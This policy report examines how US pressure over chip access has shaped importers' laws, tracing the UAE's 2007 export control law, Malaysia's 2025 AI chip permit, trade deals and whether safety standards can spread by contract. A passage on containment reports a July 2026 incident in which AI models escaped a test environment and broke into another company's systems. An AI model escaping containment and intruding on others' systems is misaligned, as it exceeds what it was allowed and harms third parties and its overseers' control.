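The best-documented case of direct pressure on a government is nearly twenty years old. Dubai was then a major transit point for illicit goods. In October 2003, authorities seized five containers of uranium centrifuge parts bound for Libya. According to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, a Malaysian company had made the parts and shipped them to a trading firm in Dubai.

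On 26 February 2007, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a new country group for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". In choosing countries for the group, BIS would consider how much cargo passed through a country, how weak its export controls were, and whether its government could or would help to stop suspicious shipments. BIS warned in *Country Group C* (2007) that countries in the group might face more licence requirements, stricter reviews and delays while officials checked buyers. The notice named no country, but Dunne (2012), in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, reports that the United States made clear that the UAE was the target.

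The Emirati government responded quickly:

- On 12 March, the day public comments closed, its economy minister said she was "very confident" that the UAE would stay off the list because of a new export control law, which it had written with the US Commerce Department (Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007)).
- The cabinet approved the draft that month. By about 16 March, a senior Commerce official had told colleagues that the UAE would not be in the group, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Burns (2007), in *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List*.
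- The president issued the law on 31 August, as the state news agency announced in WAM's *UAE president issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007).

The threat may not fully explain the UAE's export control law, which the country had started drafting much earlier. In December 2004 the UAE told the United Nations that it expected to finish the law "in the very near future". Earlier that year, the Security Council had required every state to control goods that could be used for weapons of mass destruction.

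Issa Baddour, a drafter of the law, gave American officials a similar history in September 2007. A US embassy cable, published as Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007), records that about 20 public and private institutions had worked on the law for roughly three years. Baddour said the UN requirement and American workshops had influenced it, and that the part on strategic goods followed Singapore's law because both countries were trading hubs. As an official, he had good reason to present the law as his own country's work, but the 2004 letter to the UN supports his dates.

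The United States had also been pressing the UAE before the February notice. Dunne describes at least two years of pressure and cites a July 2006 embassy cable whose title included the words "Deadline for Export Control Law" and "Interference in Internal Affairs". That pressure had not produced a law, but cabinet approval followed within weeks of a specific threat to the country's trade. The threat very probably determined when the UAE acted, but it is much less clear whether the UAE would eventually have passed a law without it. The UN and Singapore may have shaped the law's content as much as Washington did.

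Enforcement came much more slowly. Within about a year, the UAE made 14 amendments to the law in a single decree, which Dunne takes as a sign that it may have rushed the original to relieve the pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* found that by mid-2010 the government had neither issued the regulations needed to carry out the law nor fully staffed an agency to enforce it. In 2012 the UAE had still not formally published a list of controlled goods. According to the FBI, one network sent parts to Iran through a company in Dubai from October 2007 to June 2011, as part of a scheme involving more than 105,000 parts. The law did have some effect, since the UAE intercepted more suspicious cargo after 2007.

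BIS had dropped its threat when the UAE had only a draft. Dunne attributes most of the later progress to the nuclear energy programme that the UAE started in 2008. To build reactors, it had to convince foreign suppliers that sensitive equipment would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme. In 2009 it set up a licensing committee and passed a nuclear law. Members of the US Congress also proposed making nuclear cooperation conditional on stronger Emirati export controls.

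So access to foreign technology helped produce a working system, but the UAE wanted reactors for its own reasons and needed suppliers' confidence for years. The system also lasted. *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021* (UAE Legislation, 2021) covers free zones and goods in transit, which were central to the old problem. For a chip supplier, the case supports releasing chips in stages as regulations, staff and prosecutions appear, rather than all at once when a cabinet approves a bill.

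### Malaysia's 2010 act and its 2025 chip permit

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, the same month Prime Minister Najib Razak attended President Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington. The centrifuge affair had embarrassed Malaysia, which had the same UN obligation as the UAE. The timing suggests that Najib wanted something to show the Americans. But the US is not known to have made a public threat comparable to the 2007 notice, so the evidence that US pressure caused the law is weaker than for the UAE.

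Malaysia used the act for AI chips fifteen years later. On 4 July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the United States was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The ministry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) said the measure took effect immediately and advised companies to follow their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions".

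This is the clearest case so far of a chip importer changing its national rules under American pressure. The ministry could act within days because section 12 of the 2010 act already covered unlisted goods that might be misused. The act was a general law, passed under a different kind of pressure.

The legal text is narrower than the announcement. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that exporters have to give 30 days' notice only if they know or suspect that the chips may support weapons of mass destruction. A dealer sending H100s to a Chinese chatbot company could argue that the duty didn't apply. The firm was unsure whether the ministry would demand notice in every case anyway. An individual who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million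 ringgit. The text covers advanced chips from any country, which makes it broader than the announcement in that respect.

The ministry presented the permit as a way to close a gap while it considered adding American AI chips to the act's main list. Listing the chips would be a much stronger step because officials would no longer have to show what an exporter knew or suspected.

Enforcement was still at an early stage in November 2026. Malaysia's deputy trade minister told parliament that the government, with help from customs, would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government also planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once Washington officially communicated them (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI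 chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

Malaysia had an economic reason to hurry. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled. Honest operators who lose loans because of other people's smuggling have a reason to want a national rule, which is how the fourth step is supposed to work.

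On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the controls. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The 2025 permit covers chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it, so it did not give the ministry a register of importers.

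The Emirati team made a very similar request at the 2007 workshop, asking for advance notice of American-licensed goods going to or through the UAE. The American delegation offered to take the idea back to Washington. A licensing system gives the supplier's government a list of buyers, but the host country's police and customs officers need that list too. Sharing it would cost the United States much less than posting more inspectors abroad.

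Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, sees some of these conditions as a matter for the investor and its home government. When asked in parliament about American limits on where American firms can send chips they make in Malaysia, he said that if China imposed the same conditions on its companies, it would be up to them. "This is not a matter involving the government, but private companies," The Straits Times quoted him as saying. On that view, Malaysia can easily accept a condition and has no reason to turn it into a general law.

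### Trade agreements and Pax Silica

The United States has also asked for changes through trade deals. In an October 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day. Because the state itself makes this kind of commitment, it could reach every company in the country if the government carried it out.

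The clause's legal position is weak. The agreement had not entered into force when the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. Relief from those tariffs was Malaysia's main gain from the agreement. In December, Anwar was still describing negotiations over chip conditions. The clause is therefore better evidence of what the United States wants than of what Malaysian law requires. Even if it took full effect, Malaysia would have agreed to it mostly for lower tariffs, so it would be weak evidence of how much influence chip access gives the United States.

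Pax Silica, an American-led declaration of December 2025 on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres, is looser still. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia were among the first to sign, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. Members promise to cooperate and to protect sensitive technology, but the declaration isn't legally binding and has no test that a country's AI laws must pass. Singapore still became one of the five countries that need licences under the November 2026 rule, so governments may see less to gain from turning the declaration into law.

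### Importers with AI safety laws

No importing country is publicly known to have adopted a law on weight security or model evaluation in order to get chips. The Emirati and Malaysian measures all deal with chip diversion, as the United States asked.

Some importers do have safety laws, but they passed them for other reasons. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks. The AI Diffusion Rule, which let Korea and other allies buy chips fairly freely, appeared the following month, so Korea can't have passed its law to win that access. The European Union also had no chip condition to meet when it adopted its AI Act earlier in 2024.

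Importers that train no models might find a duty to contain the models they run more useful. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain powerful models. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It adds that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. A country with many rented data centres would have its own reasons to require containment, since an escaping agent could damage local networks first. None of the published chip conditions requires it.

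### What the United States has to offer for copying

The drafters could choose from three existing systems. At the 2007 workshop, American officials explained how the United States reviews licence applications and described two successful prosecutions. The UAE had borrowed an outdated list of controlled goods from Singapore, so the officials also gave the Emirati lawyers the EU's list, which the officials considered the international standard.

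An American official who wanted Indonesia to require safety tests would have much less federal law to point to. Belfield wrote in 2024 that US developers had to report their largest training runs, their security measures and their test results. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those requirements in January 2025. A new order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework, which is less than California and the EU require. Under it, developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release.

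| | US federal framework, 2026 | California's frontier AI law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that agree to take part | Those with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those selling models with systemic risk in the EU, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Testing | Early government access | Publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks |
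| Weight security | No general duty published | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Protect the model and the machines it runs on |
| Penalty | None for declining to take part | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The federal government has more power than the label "voluntary" suggests, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month. But it did so through a private letter to one company, which a foreign legislature can't copy.

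The European Union is in a much better position than the United States to spread evaluation rules. It already applies them at home, including to foreign developers that sell in Europe, and any country can copy the text, as many did with European privacy law. But the EU doesn't control the chips. If it asked Indonesia to test models, it could offer a law to copy but not access to Nvidia's products, whereas the United States could offer the products but has no such law.

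This leads to the argument that a supplier country can't spread a duty it does not impose on its own firms. A duty with no domestic version has no tested legal text, no experienced inspectors and no court decisions to settle what it means. Importers can reasonably ask why a data centre in Jakarta should do what one in Virginia need not, and may suspect that the real aim is to handicap them. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, makes the related complaint that inspections and one-sided disclosure under the withdrawn worldwide rule of March 2026 would have turned foreign data centres into something like American enclaves.

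The Diffusion Rule would have required validated data centres abroad to meet the FedRAMP High security standard, although a private American data centre could buy chips at home without meeting it. Some operators would probably have accepted this condition to get 320,000 chips, so the claim that the United States can't spread standards it doesn't require at home is too strong. The claim is more convincing about parliaments, which have to justify a law to voters and domestic companies and can't simply point to a bigger chip allocation for one firm.

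The United States could also remove the inconsistency by setting similar conditions at home. Belfield suggests that governments let domestic developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if those developers submit to oversight. If American companies had to accept safety tests to get chips in Texas, it would be much easier to ask the same of a company in Jakarta.

### Contracts and technical standards

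The other answer to the argument is that standards can spread without a statute. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard wrote common rules for protecting customers' card data and made shops around the world follow them by contract. In 2009, after the rules had spread widely, Nevada required businesses there that accept cards to comply by law.

The American AI Exports Program could work in a similar way for weight security. According to Fudan University, some groups of companies will keep a standard package ready to sell to one country after another. If twenty governments buy the same package, they get much the same security without each having to pass a law. Local engineers would learn to run it, and a regulator that later wanted a national standard could base it on the package that already worked in its own ministries.

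Card companies had two advantages that chip sellers lack. They could see and count the losses from fraud, whereas an operator may never notice that someone has copied a model's weights. They could also cut off a shop within a day, while installed chips keep working. Contracts could still lead a firm to adopt weight security throughout its operations, because customers want their own models protected.

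Contracts are less promising for safety evaluation, since the people a dangerous model might harm are mostly not parties to them, and someone has to require the tests on their behalf. Indonesia could copy a testing requirement from the EU's AI Act, but no published American condition would entitle it to more chips for doing so.
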